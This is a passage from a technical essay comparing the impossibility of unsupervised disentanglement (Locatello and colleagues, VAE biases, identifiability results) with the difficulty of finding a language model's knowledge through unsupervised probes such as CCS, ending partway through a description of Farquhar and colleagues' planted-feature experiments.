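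Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) adapted this kind of result to disentanglement in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They proved that some of the alternative solutions mix every factor into every coordinate.

Their Theorem 1 runs as follows. Let $\mathbf{z}$ consist of $d > 1$ latent factors with a density of the form $p(\mathbf{z}) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p(z_i)$, which means that the factors are independent. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ from the support of $\mathbf{z}$ (the set of values it can take) onto itself such that

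$$\frac{\partial f_i(\mathbf{u})}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for almost every } \mathbf{u} \text{ and for all } i \text{ and } j,$$

$$P(\mathbf{z} \leq \mathbf{u}) = P(f(\mathbf{z}) \leq \mathbf{u}) \quad \text{for all } \mathbf{u} \text{ in the support.}$$

The condition on the derivatives means that a small change in any one factor changes all the new coordinates, so Locatello and colleagues call $\mathbf{z}$ and $f(\mathbf{z})$ completely entangled. The condition on the probabilities means that the new coordinates have the same distribution as the original factors, so they are also independent.

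Rotating the factors directly would not give such a function in general. As the square and the diamond show, a rotation leaves a visible trace unless the cloud is round. The proof therefore makes the cloud round before rotating it. A function $g$ replaces each factor with its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1. A function $h$ replaces each percentile with the matching value on the bell curve, so the factors now form a round Gaussian cloud. Next comes an orthogonal matrix $A$, which rotates or reflects the cloud without changing its distribution. Undoing $h$ and $g$ returns everything to the original scale:

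$$f(\mathbf{u}) = g^{-1}\left(h^{-1}\left(A\, h(g(\mathbf{u}))\right)\right)$$

Any orthogonal matrix without zero entries works. Locatello and colleagues show that there are infinitely many with the reflections $A = I - 2\mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^{\top}$, where $\mathbf{v}$ has first entry $\sqrt{\alpha}$ and all other entries $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/(d-1)}$. Each $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5 gives a different matrix.

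### A worked example

One example is a set of pictures of a disc whose horizontal position and brightness are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The percentile step leaves these values unchanged, because a value of 0.84 is already at the 84th percentile.

A disc at position 0.50 with brightness 0.84 has Gaussian values (0, 0.99), because 50% of values on the standard bell curve lie below 0 and 84% lie below 0.99. A clockwise rotation by 45 degrees turns a point $(a, b)$ into $\left((a+b)/\sqrt{2},\, (b-a)/\sqrt{2}\right)$, so (0, 0.99) becomes (0.70, 0.70). About 76% of values on the bell curve lie below 0.70, so the disc's new coordinates are (0.76, 0.76).

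The table follows the disc as it moves from left to right while its brightness stays at 0.84:

| Position, brightness | Gaussian values | After rotation | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16, 0.84 | −0.99, 0.99 | 0.00, 1.41 | 0.50, 0.92 |
| 0.50, 0.84 | 0.00, 0.99 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.76, 0.76 |
| 0.84, 0.84 | 0.99, 0.99 | 1.41, 0.00 | 0.92, 0.50 |

Although only the position changes from row to row, both new coordinates change. Over many pictures, the new coordinates still fill the unit square as evenly as position and brightness do, and they are just as independent of each other.

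The derivatives confirm that this happens everywhere and not only at the chosen points. If $a_j$ is a Gaussian value before the rotation, $b_i$ a value after it, and $\varphi$ the height of the bell curve, then for uniform factors

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial u_j} = A_{ij}\,\frac{\varphi(b_i)}{\varphi(a_j)}$$

The bell curve never touches zero, and neither does any entry of this rotation matrix, so no derivative is zero.

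Now suppose a network recovers position and brightness perfectly. A different program could have drawn the same pictures by taking the two new coordinates as its settings and converting them to position and brightness before drawing the disc. The two programs are equally likely to produce any given picture, so a network trained on the pictures learns the same representation whichever program drew them. That representation is disentangled with respect to position and brightness but completely entangled with respect to the other program's settings. No method that relies on the pictures alone can recover the right settings for both programs.

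In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello and colleagues stress that the result holds even with infinite data, so adding more pictures doesn't help.

The second program takes a pointless detour, so it is reasonable to think nobody would write it. But that judgement relies on knowledge of drawing programs that the distribution of the pictures doesn't contain. Locatello and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating data, while real ones may have a structure that a method can exploit. They conclude that success requires both a method with an inductive bias towards particular solutions and data with a matching property that makes those solutions the true factors. The theorem covers only independent factors, although they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

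### An experiment with 12,000 models

An impossibility theorem about arbitrary data does not establish how well existing methods work on actual images. Several methods had reported good results by 2019, so Locatello and colleagues tested six of them under identical conditions.

All six build on the variational autoencoder (VAE). An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses a picture into a few numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from them. In a VAE, the encoder gives a mean and a variance for each number, and the decoder receives the mean plus random noise of that variance. Training minimises

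$$L = \text{reconstruction error} + \beta \cdot D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the encoder's noisy output is from a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates. With $\beta = 1$ this is the ordinary VAE. Raising $\beta$ gives the β-VAE, which limits how much information the numbers can carry. AnnealedVAE starts with a tight limit and relaxes it gradually. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise dependence between the coordinates, and two versions of DIP-VAE push the overall distribution of the numbers towards independence.

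Locatello and colleagues trained each of six methods at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds (the starting point for all the random choices in training), on seven datasets of mostly synthetic images, for a total of 12,600 models. They kept the network design, the optimiser and the number of latent coordinates the same. They knew the true factors, so they could score every model on six measures of disentanglement. One of these, the mutual information gap, compares the two coordinates that carry the most information about each factor. The gap is large if one coordinate carries nearly all the information and zero if both carry equal amounts.

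The penalties largely worked as intended, since the encoder's noisy outputs became less correlated. But researchers normally use the encoder's means as the representation, and for most of the methods the means became more correlated as the penalty grew.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in the scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. In many cases, a run with a poor setting scored higher than a run with a good one because of the seed.

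These averages combine datasets with very different results. Averaged over the six measures, the choice of method alone explained about 65% of the variation on SmallNORB, which contains photographs of toys, and 63% on Scream-dSprites, which places simple shapes on patches of Munch's *The Scream*. On the other five datasets, it explained between 19% and 34%. The choice of method can matter a great deal, but Locatello and colleagues found no method that was consistently best.

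### Choosing a good model without labels

If some runs succeed and others fail, a user could train many models and keep the best. But identifying the best model requires the true factors, because all six measures of disentanglement depend on them. Locatello and colleagues checked whether quantities available without labels, such as the reconstruction error or the full training loss, could replace these measures. They found some correlations with the disentanglement scores but no consistent pattern.

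They also tried choosing the method and penalty strength on data with known factors and carrying that choice over to other data. In 10,000 trials, they compared the chosen setting, trained with a new seed, with a randomly picked model. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the chosen setting did at least as well:

| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same measure | 80.7 | 59.3 |
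| Different measure | 62.6 | 54.9 |

A choice no better than chance would score around 50%. The 80.7% shows that good settings exist and can be found with labels. The right-hand column shows the situation of a user without labels, and most of the advantage disappears there. Even with a good setting, the user still wouldn't know which of its 50 runs went well.

### Whether disentanglement helps with later tasks

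Locatello and colleagues also tested whether classifiers need fewer examples to learn from disentangled representations. They trained simple classifiers to predict the true factors from each representation, and divided the accuracy after 100 examples by the accuracy after 10,000. A ratio close to 1 means that the extra examples barely helped. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably correlate with higher ratios. An exception was Shapes3D, a dataset of coloured objects in a room, where two of the measures correlated with better learning from few examples for one type of classifier.

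Accuracy rose with the disentanglement scores on some datasets. But some of those scores may partly measure how much information a representation holds, in which case the correlation is little evidence that disentanglement improves accuracy. The models in the study also rarely disentangled the factors well, so the results are weak evidence about how a well-disentangled representation would perform. The 2020 commentary cites later studies that found benefits for fairness and abstract visual reasoning.

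The experiment has other limits, most of which Locatello and colleagues state. The factors were few and independent, and all the models used the same network design. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (2020) expanded the experiment to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached the same main conclusions.

### Why variational autoencoders sometimes succeed

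Some runs did separate the factors well, which would rarely happen by chance. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) traced this success to a detail of the encoder that they believe engineers chose for computational convenience.

In its ideal form, the VAE objective has the same value for a representation and a rotated copy of it. If the encoder's output is rotated and the decoder undoes the rotation, the reconstructions don't change. The KL term doesn't change either, because the standard Gaussian is symmetric under rotation. In practice, however, engineers restrict the encoder to noise with a diagonal covariance matrix, so it can set the amount of noise for each coordinate but can't correlate the noise between coordinates. A rotated copy would generally need correlated noise to work equally well, so under this restriction some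 rotations achieve a better objective value than others.

Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a decoder that turns two latent numbers, $x$ and $y$, into three outputs: $4x + y$, $-3x + y$ and $5x - y$. If the encoder adds noise with variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$, the expected squared error of the outputs is

$$(4^2 + 3^2 + 5^2)\,\sigma_x^2 + (1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2)\,\sigma_y^2 = 50\sigma_x^2 + 3\sigma_y^2$$

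The encoder can't simply remove the noise, because the KL term penalizes precision. For a given penalty, the product of the two variances is fixed. If that product is 1, the smallest possible error is $2\sqrt{50 \times 3} \approx 24.5$, which the encoder reaches by adding little noise to the influential number $x$ and much more to $y$.

After a rotation by 45 degrees, the error becomes $30.5\sigma_x^2 + 22.5\sigma_y^2$. The two coefficients are now similar, so there is no unimportant coordinate to put the noise on, and the smallest possible error rises to 52.4. Training therefore favours axes whose effects on the picture are as unequal as possible. Principal component analysis works in much the same way, taking the direction of largest variance first. Rolínek and colleagues prove that, under conditions typical of trained VAEs, the effects of the optimal axes are at right angles in pixel space,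 at least locally around each picture.

These optimal axes need not be the true factors. In the example, the effects of $x$ and $y$ are not quite perpendicular. Rotating the axes by about 5 degrees makes their effects perpendicular and lowers the error from 24.5 to 23.2. A VAE that minimised the error would learn the rotated axes, even if $x$ and $y$ were the true factors.

To test the explanation, Rolínek and colleagues removed the restriction on the noise. On dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes, the β-VAE's disentanglement score fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. The explanation predicts this fall, though the scores varied widely between runs.

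### When the data stop cooperating

If VAEs succeed because the true factors happen to line up with the directions that VAE training favors, they should fail when the data is changed to break that alignment. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) tested this in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*. They trained a network to add a faint pattern to each image, designed so that an entangled representation would reconstruct the images with a lower loss than a disentangled one. The pattern left the factors behind each image unchanged. As a control, they added random noise of the same maximum size to the original images.

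These are the average mutual information gaps on Shapes3D over ten runs:

| Method | Original images | Designed pattern | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The designed pattern sharply reduced the scores of all four VAE methods, while random noise did not. The pattern hardly changed the score of PCL, a nonlinear ICA method that is not a VAE and uses the order of images in time. More surprisingly, SlowVAE evidently still depended on the convenient alignment, even though it also uses time in a way that should make the factors identifiable in theory. So a proof that a model is identifiable doesn't guarantee that training succeeds for the reason given in the proof.

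The contrast was weaker on dSprites. The β-VAE's score fell from 0.23 to 0.07 with the designed pattern, but random noise also lowered it, to 0.14, probably because noise hides the fainter factors in such simple images. Zietlow and colleagues built the pattern using the true factors and a deliberately chosen bad model, so these results don't show how often natural images have the same effect on a VAE, or whether real data have the convenient alignment at all.

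### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

Without the true factors, researchers can still test whether a network learns the same representation when they train it again. The 2020 commentary by Locatello and colleagues mentions a proposal to choose models by this kind of stability. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions that clarify how much such a test can establish.

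Let $f$ and $f'$ be the representations from any two training runs that both reach the lowest possible loss, and let $u$ be the true factors. A model has statistical identifiability, up to an error $\epsilon$, if the two runs always agree after some simple transformation $h$, such as a rotation or a reordering of the coordinates:

$$\lVert f - h \circ f' \rVert \leq \epsilon$$

It has structural identifiability if every such run matches the true factors after a simple transformation:

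$$\lVert h \circ f - u \rVert \leq \epsilon$$

Runs can match each other without matching the truth, although runs that all match the truth must also match each other to within about twice their error. In the decoder example of Rolínek and colleagues, every run that reaches the lowest error finds the same two axes, apart from order and sign, but those axes are 5 degrees away from $x$ and $y$. Repeating the training would not reveal the mistake, since all the runs share the bias that causes it.

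Statistical identifiability requires much weaker assumptions. Nelson and colleagues prove an approximate version for the internal layers of many kinds of network, including language models. It holds when the network's outputs are identifiable and the later layers don't distort distances too much, a condition they say is difficult to check. The proof also assumes unlimited data and perfect training.

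They then measured agreement between real networks that had the same design but were trained separately. For two copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the average mismatch was 0.219 of the width of the representation space when the researchers could only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. The best linear transformation lowered it to 0.131. For a pair of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of images, the mismatch fell from 0.197 to 0.036. Nelson and colleagues describe the language models' agreement as excellent, but by these figures the image models agreed far more closely after the linear transformation.

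To get from agreement to the true factors, Nelson and colleagues had to add assumptions about how the data arise, including that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian and that distances between factors roughly carry over to distances between images. Under those assumptions, training an ordinary autoencoder and applying linear ICA to its latent numbers should recover the factors. On four image datasets, this raised the average score for how far each coordinate follows a single factor from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the β-VAE. On photographs of a real robot arm, however, the method scored 0.44, below the 0.51 of β-TCVAE. They also followed an earlier protocol that uses the true factors to select which models to report, so the scores are best cases, and the problem of choosing a model without labels remains unsolved.

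## Where the two impossibility results match and where they differ

Farquhar and colleagues say in one sentence that their result is analogous to the finding that researchers seemingly cannot identify disentangled representations without supervision, but they do not develop the analogy. Locatello and colleagues use nearly the same words about their experiments, in which they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. Their theorem is a separate and stronger claim, so a comparison has to look at the theorems. The table below, the examples without a named source and the judgements about what each difference implies are original analysis and are not established in either literature.

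### The argument they share

Both theorems rely on a transformation that changes the answer but leaves the score alone. Let $s$ be a solution, $L(s)$ its loss and $T$ the transformation. If

$$L(T(s)) = L(s)$$

while $s$ and $T(s)$ disagree about the thing we want to know, then a low loss gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

The simplest case is an ordinary autoencoder, which Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use as a warning to people who study the insides of language models. Let $r$ be the encoder, $q$ the decoder and $a$ any reversible scrambling of the numbers between them. Then

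$$\lVert x - q(r(x)) \rVert^2 = \lVert x - (q \circ a)(a^{-1} \circ r(x)) \rVert^2$$

The new encoder mixes the numbers together and the new decoder undoes the mixing, so the reconstruction is the same. If one number used to track speech and another music, each may now track a blend of the two.

The two theorems correspond as follows:

| | Searching for knowledge with CCS | Disentangling images |
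|---|---|---|
| What researchers observe | Activations on contrast pairs | Unlabelled pictures |
| What they seek | The feature that follows what the model takes to be true | All the independent factors behind the pictures |
| What the method rewards | Confident probabilities that add up to one | Accurate reconstruction from independent coordinates |
| What leaves the reward unchanged | Flipping both outputs on any chosen questions | Rotating the factors after making them Gaussian |
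| Which ambiguity is harmless | The sign, which one bit of label information settles | The order and scale of the factors |
| What then decides the outcome | Which features are salient, what a linear probe can express, the starting weights | The restriction on the encoder's noise, the directions of variance in the data, the random seed |

The last row shows a closer match than the theorems alone suggest. In both fields, a method with an elaborate objective turned out to behave much like principal component analysis (PCA). Zietlow and colleagues prove that a VAE picks exactly the PCA directions in a simplified linear case. For CCS the evidence is experimental. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA had similar accuracy and gave the same answer to individual questions more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would.

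The two results match less closely in the row about transformations. A VAE's encoder and decoder are flexible networks that can compensate for any rotation of the latent variables, so the rotated solutions are within the space that training searches. A linear probe can flip its answers to an arbitrary selection of questions only by memorising them, so CCS has far fewer realistic alternative solutions than the $2^N$ labellings in the theorem.

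### One loss or every method

Two different sets of factors can produce identical distributions of pictures, so any disentanglement method that uses only pictures must be wrong about at least one of the sets. The probe theorems apply only to a particular loss, so they don't cover a method that uses another loss or adds an assumption about how models store knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues speculate, without proving it, that such methods could still identify another agent's beliefs as the model's own.

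The wider theorem covers every method, but it too is limited, because it doesn't cover every kind of data. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) presents its result as a direct challenge to the impossibility claim. It shows that the factors are identifiable if they are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and small changes in different factors alter the picture in perpendicular directions. The two results don't conflict, because the last condition restricts how the pictures arise and the impossibility theorem assumes no such restriction.

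An impossibility theorem about knowledge that covered every method would need two models that the method cannot distinguish but whose knowledge differs. If the method can inspect the whole network, no such pair exists under Farquhar and colleagues' definition of knowledge, because two models with the same weights encode the same information.

For methods that read a single layer, however, such a pair is easy to describe. Suppose networks A and B have identical first 20 layers. At layer 20 of both, one direction represents whether a statement is accurate, and another represents whether most people believe it. A's later layers use the accuracy direction to answer questions, while B's use the popular-belief direction. The two networks have the same activations at layer 20 on every text, so any method that reads only those activations must pick the same direction in both. If a model's own view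 is the one its later layers rely on, the method is wrong about at least one of the networks.

This argument has the same form as the disentanglement theorem, and it covers CCS, PCA, k-means and any later method with the same restriction. But it depends on a debatable definition of knowledge. Someone who counts any accurate representation as knowledge would say that both networks know the same things. The argument also shows only that such a pair of networks could exist, and training may rarely produce anything like network B.

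### Activations that training has shaped

Unlike raw pictures, activations come from a network trained to predict text. This might make truth easier to find than the factors behind a picture.

One reason for optimism is that a model's predictions constrain its final representations quite tightly. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, study models that give the next word $y$ after a text $x$ a probability of the form

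$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\mathbf{f}(x)^{\top}\mathbf{g}(y)\right)$$

where $\mathbf{f}$ represents the text and $\mathbf{g}$ the word. They prove that if two such models make the same predictions, a reversible linear transformation relates the parts of their representations that affect those predictions. This extends the main theorem of *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020), whose experiments also found that real representations moved towards this kind of agreement as models and datasets grew. Under suitable conditions, a linear property then holds in all the models that make the same predictions or in none of them. The ambiguity is much smaller than in nonlinear mixtures, where the alternatives can bend the factors in any way. The result concerns the final representation, though, while researchers often probe earlier layers.

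Even a linear ambiguity can make a variance-based search pick the wrong direction. Suppose the pair differences at the final layer have a variance of 4 along a truth direction and 1 along some other feature. PCA then picks the truth direction. If we multiply the other feature by 3 and divide the matching output weights by 3, the model's predictions don't change, but that feature's variance becomes 9 and PCA picks it instead. CCS is less affected because this rescaling doesn't change the lowest loss a linear probe can reach, though training from random weights may still produce a different probe. So even when the model's predictions guarantee that a truth direction exists, an unsupervised method may not find it.

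Training may also create a truth direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this happens because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. In a collection of news articles labelled for whether each event happened, two event mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if they were independent (0.09% of the time against 0.044%).

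They tested the idea on artificial texts that paired two subjects with an attribute each, such as France's capital with Paris and Churchill's nationality with British. With probability $\rho$ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. A model that can tell whether the first attribute is correct can predict the second one better. With a large number of possible attributes, the saving in loss is

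$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

Knowing whether a text is true provides one bit of information when half the texts are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Small transformers trained on such texts first memorised the facts and then, more slowly, developed a linear separation between true and false. In the simplest version, the separation at the first attribute exists only if the network has a normalisation step. A routine engineering choice also determined the geometry in the VAE.

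These experiments support the idea that training can favour truth, but they define "truth" as the attribute that most often accompanies a subject in the training data. A misconception that people repeat more often than its correction would count as true. Ravfogel and colleagues also link their hypothesis to the idea that models learn to represent more and less truthful kinds of speaker. The same training pressure could therefore produce both a truth direction and the directions that are hardest to distinguish from it.

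### One feature instead of all of them

Disentanglement requires every factor to have its own coordinate, while a knowledge probe needs only one direction. An example from Rolínek and colleagues shows how much easier this can be. They take a representation of faces with coordinates for the angle of the face $a$, skin brightness $s$ and hair length $h$, and rotate it:

$$\begin{aligned} z_1 &= 0.75a + 0.25s + 0.61h \\ z_2 &= 0.25a + 0.75s - 0.61h \\ z_3 &= -0.61a + 0.61s + 0.50h \end{aligned}$$

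None of the new coordinates has a clear meaning, so the representation is no longer disentangled. But a linear probe trained with labels for the angle works as well as before, because $a = 0.75z_1 + 0.25z_2 - 0.61z_3$ up to rounding. Joshi and colleagues point out more generally that different tasks need different degrees of identification. A yes-or-no classifier can still work after any reversible linear transformation of the representation, while editing individual pieces of knowledge requires each coordinate to be identifiable.

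However, searching for a model's knowledge also requires deciding what each feature means, which disentanglement does not. Suppose a method perfectly separated 1,000 yes-or-no features of a language model and listed them in an arbitrary order. It would have succeeded by the standards of disentanglement, which treat order as harmless. Someone looking for the model's knowledge would still have to choose one feature out of 1,000, which takes about 10 bits, plus one more for its sign. A few dozen questions with known answers could supply that much information, but only if the features disagree on those questions.

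### Known factors and a disputed target

Researchers who work on disentanglement usually know the factors behind their test images, because a program drew the images from those factors. They can therefore measure a failure precisely, as Zietlow and colleagues did when a faint pattern made the scores of several VAEs collapse. But which factors count as "true" is partly a convention, because they are the ones the program used.

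A language model comes with no such program. Joshi and colleagues note that interpretability research lacks true labels for the concepts inside a model, and suggest asking what a representation lets a researcher do. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

Without an agreed target, it is harder to confirm that a method has succeeded. It is also harder to prove a general impossibility result, because the proof must state precisely what the method failed to find. The example of networks A and B gives a clear result only after we define a model's own view as the one it uses.

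### Intervening on the network

A researcher can alter a network's activations and watch the output, but can't move an object in a fixed set of pictures to see what else changes. Pushing the activations along the popular-belief direction would change network B's answers but not network A's. Intervention therefore distinguishes two networks that no method limited to reading layer 20 could tell apart. This is the strongest reason to think finding a model's knowledge is more tractable than unsupervised disentanglement.

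Interventions also leave some ambiguity. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for instance to make it more truthful. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) note that a small push of strength $\alpha$ along $v$ changes the output by roughly $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ measures how sensitive the output is to each activation. If another direction $v_0$ has no effect, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ produce the same change, and the output alone can't determine which of them the model "really" uses.

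They also added random perpendicular directions to steering vectors in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For truthfulness, the average standardised difference in the scored outputs was about 0.09 in both models, below the usual 0.2 threshold for a negligible effect. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because most random directions probably do little anyway, and the proof assumes the same directions are ineffective for every prompt, although $J$ varies from prompt to prompt. A vector can also have some useless components and still show that the model relies on something in that direction.

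Results from networks small enough to search exhaustively are more troubling. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. They found many subnetworks that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and several consistent interpretations of a given subnetwork. Two different candidate algorithms also passed a causal test without error. The test replaces an internal value with the one from another input and checks whether the outputs of the network and the algorithm change in the same way. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if each predicts or controls the network's behaviour. That is less reassuring for knowledge, because two explanations could agree on every question people can check and differ on the others.

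The same causal test is uninformative if researchers may use any function, however complicated, to match activations to the steps of an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak conditions, such a function can match any network to any algorithm. In their experiments, even untrained language models with random weights passed the test with 100% accuracy on a grammatical task. Restricting the match to linear functions avoids the problem, but requires assuming that the network stores the relevant information linearly. Intervention therefore adds evidence, but researchers still have to make assumptions.

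### How strong the analogy is

The analogy is strong as an argument about evidence. In both fields, a low loss doesn't show that a method has found the intended target when other solutions reach the same loss. Locatello and colleagues asked researchers to state the inductive biases and supervision that their methods depend on. Anyone who says that a probe has found a model's knowledge should also name the property that separates knowledge from the other solutions, and test it independently of the loss.

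The analogy doesn't prove that every method of finding a model's knowledge must fail. The disentanglement theorem is broad because the methods it covers receive only pictures. The nearest equivalent for language models covers only methods that read one layer, and it holds only if we define a model's own view by what its later layers use. Neither theorem rules out a method that also intervenes on the network or examines its weights, so whether such a method can succeed depends on how real models store and use what they know.

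## Experiments that plant a distracting feature

Theorem 1 shows that a labelling unrelated to truth can reach a perfect loss, but only experiments can show whether CCS ever learns one. Farquhar and colleagues ran five experiments. In three, they planted a feature in the prompt and checked whether the unsupervised methods followed the correct answers or the planted feature. A fourth tested how the methods respond when only the prompt's wording changes, and the fifth compared the answers of CCS and PCA.

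The results date from 2023 and concern models that are now old. Burns and colleagues had also used one of them, T5-11B, which has 11 billion weights. T5-FLAN-XXL is a version of T5-11B trained further to follow instructions. Chinchilla-70B is a DeepMind model from 2022 with 70 billion weights. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) repeats the idea with newer methods on Llama 3.1 8B.

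### The shared set-up

Farquhar and colleagues used datasets of film reviews, questions about a passage, and topic classification from Burns and colleagues. They recorded activations at the last token of each text, at layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla and at the output of T5's encoder. They then trained CCS (with the symmetrised loss), PCA and k-means on the standard prompts, and again on prompts that differed only in the planted text.

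They also used an untrained probe with random weights as a floor and a probe trained with labels as a ceiling. The ceiling is a little high, because they measured it on the same questions they had used to train that probe.

They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss out of ten. The difference mattered because CCS runs on the same data sometimes learned quite different features.

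### Two random words

The standard film-review prompt contains the review and then "Between positive and negative, the sentiment of this example is", followed by "positive" in one text of the pair and "negative" in the other. Farquhar and colleagues added a full stop and one more word to the end of each text. They used "Banana" in both texts of the pair for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the other half. The extra word is therefore unrelated to the review and to the answer.

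With the standard prompt, all three unsupervised methods classified the reviews well from Chinchilla's activations. With the extra word, their accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance (50%). PCA and k-means mostly sorted the reviews by the planted word instead. The CCS runs differed only in their random starting weights, but they fell into two groups. A substantial number distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy, and the others did not. The probe trained with labels still worked, so the activations still contained the reviews' sentiment.

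The test is harsh in that the planted word comes last, so the researchers read the network's activations at "Banana" or "Shed" itself, where we would expect that word's identity to be prominent. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a real dataset is unlikely to contain such a drastic feature.

The unsupervised methods did not always find the planted word. On topic classification with Chinchilla, the activation differences varied most with the correct choice and second most with the planted word. PCA and k-means still found the correct answer, while CCS sometimes found the correct answer and sometimes the planted word. T5-11B gave similar results to Chinchilla on the reviews and the passage questions, but with lower accuracy. On topics, all the unsupervised methods were near chance with T5-11B, even though a probe trained with labels could solve the task. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected by the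 planted word, but some CCS runs still learned it.

These exceptions support the explanation that the methods find whatever is most salient, which is sometimes truth.

### Alice's stated opinion

The second experiment replaced the random word with a character's opinion, which could plausibly occur in real text. The new prompt introduces Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After the review comes a line such as "Alice thinks it is positive", then a question asking for the reader's own view, and finally "I think it is" with the attached answer. Farquhar and colleagues assigned Alice's opinions at random, so they were as likely to be wrong as right.

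All three methods now predicted Alice's opinion with high accuracy but predicted the actual sentiment of the reviews poorly. This time the CCS runs agreed. A plot of Chinchilla's activation differences showed two large groups, one for each of Alice's opinions, and each group split by the review's actual sentiment. The pattern was similar on the other two datasets and at every Chinchilla layer the researchers tried.

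They also varied how often the prompt stated Alice's view, from no mention to seven. One mention was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B. T5-FLAN-XXL needed more, so they used five for that model's main results, and even then some CCS runs did not track her view. They suspect that training to follow instructions made this model more robust.

Farquhar and colleagues point out in a footnote that two explanations fit their results equally well. The probe may have found a representation of what Alice believes, or it may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's line matches the one at the end. In every contrast pair, the words match in one text and not in the other, so a match detector gives perfectly consistent answers without representing Alice at all.

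The probe could instead be tracking how expected the last word is, because the sentence about everyone copying Alice makes the text more likely to continue by agreeing with her. Leaving out that sentence would make this explanation less plausible. Having Alice say she "loved" or "hated" the film would remove the matching words.

### Alice's habit of getting companies wrong

In the third experiment, the prompt never states Alice's opinion about the text being classified. The task is to choose which of two topics, such as "company" and "animal", fits a short text. The prompt first shows three examples that Alice has answered. In the standard version, she gets all three right. In the modified version, she is right about an album but wrong about two companies, and the prompt explains that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "Company". The prompt then gives a fourth text, two possible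 topics, and one of those topics as Alice's answer.

Half of the test texts were about companies and half were about the other 13 topics. A probe that follows the correct answers should succeed on both halves, while one that follows Alice should get the company texts wrong and the others right, for about 50% accuracy overall. At 50%, the usual way of choosing which side of the probe means "true" would be close to arbitrary. Farquhar and colleagues therefore chose the side using only the texts that weren't about companies, where Alice is right.

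With Chinchilla and the standard prompt, the methods did well on both halves. With the modified prompt, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on the other topics. Vikrant Varma, one of the researchers, later said in a talk that about half of the probes had learned the anti-capitalist feature instead of the truth feature.

PCA and k-means mostly kept giving the correct answers. In the modified condition, a plot of the activations showed four clusters, one for each combination of the correct choice and whether the text was about a company. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a sign that these methods are also sensitive to the change. The clusters do show that the model represents the distinction strongly, but the PCA and k-means classifiers didn't switch to predicting Alice's opinion.

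The effect also appeared in only one of the three models. With T5-11B, CCS scored about 60% on the other topics and much higher on companies under both prompts, apparently because it had mostly learned to recognise companies. With T5-FLAN-XXL, accuracy was high throughout.

The wording of the prompt makes the result harder to interpret. The last line of each text reports what Alice says. If Alice always answers wrongly about companies, a text in which she gives the wrong answer is an accurate report. The half of the probes that prefer that text may be tracking whether the whole sentence is true, and the other half may be tracking whether her answer is correct. Both are reasonable meanings of "true", and which one CCS found depended on its random starting weights. So the experiment is good evidence that the loss doesn't determine what a probe finds, but weaker evidence that the probes track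 a false opinion instead of the truth.

### Three wordings of the same question

The fourth experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to test whether models repeat common misconceptions. The standard prompt consists of a question, a possible answer, a request to say whether the answer is true or false, and then one of those two words. A "literal" prompt starts with instructions to take each question literally, avoid common myths, and decline to comment unless completely certain. A "professor" prompt presents the same instructions as ones given to a Professor Smith.

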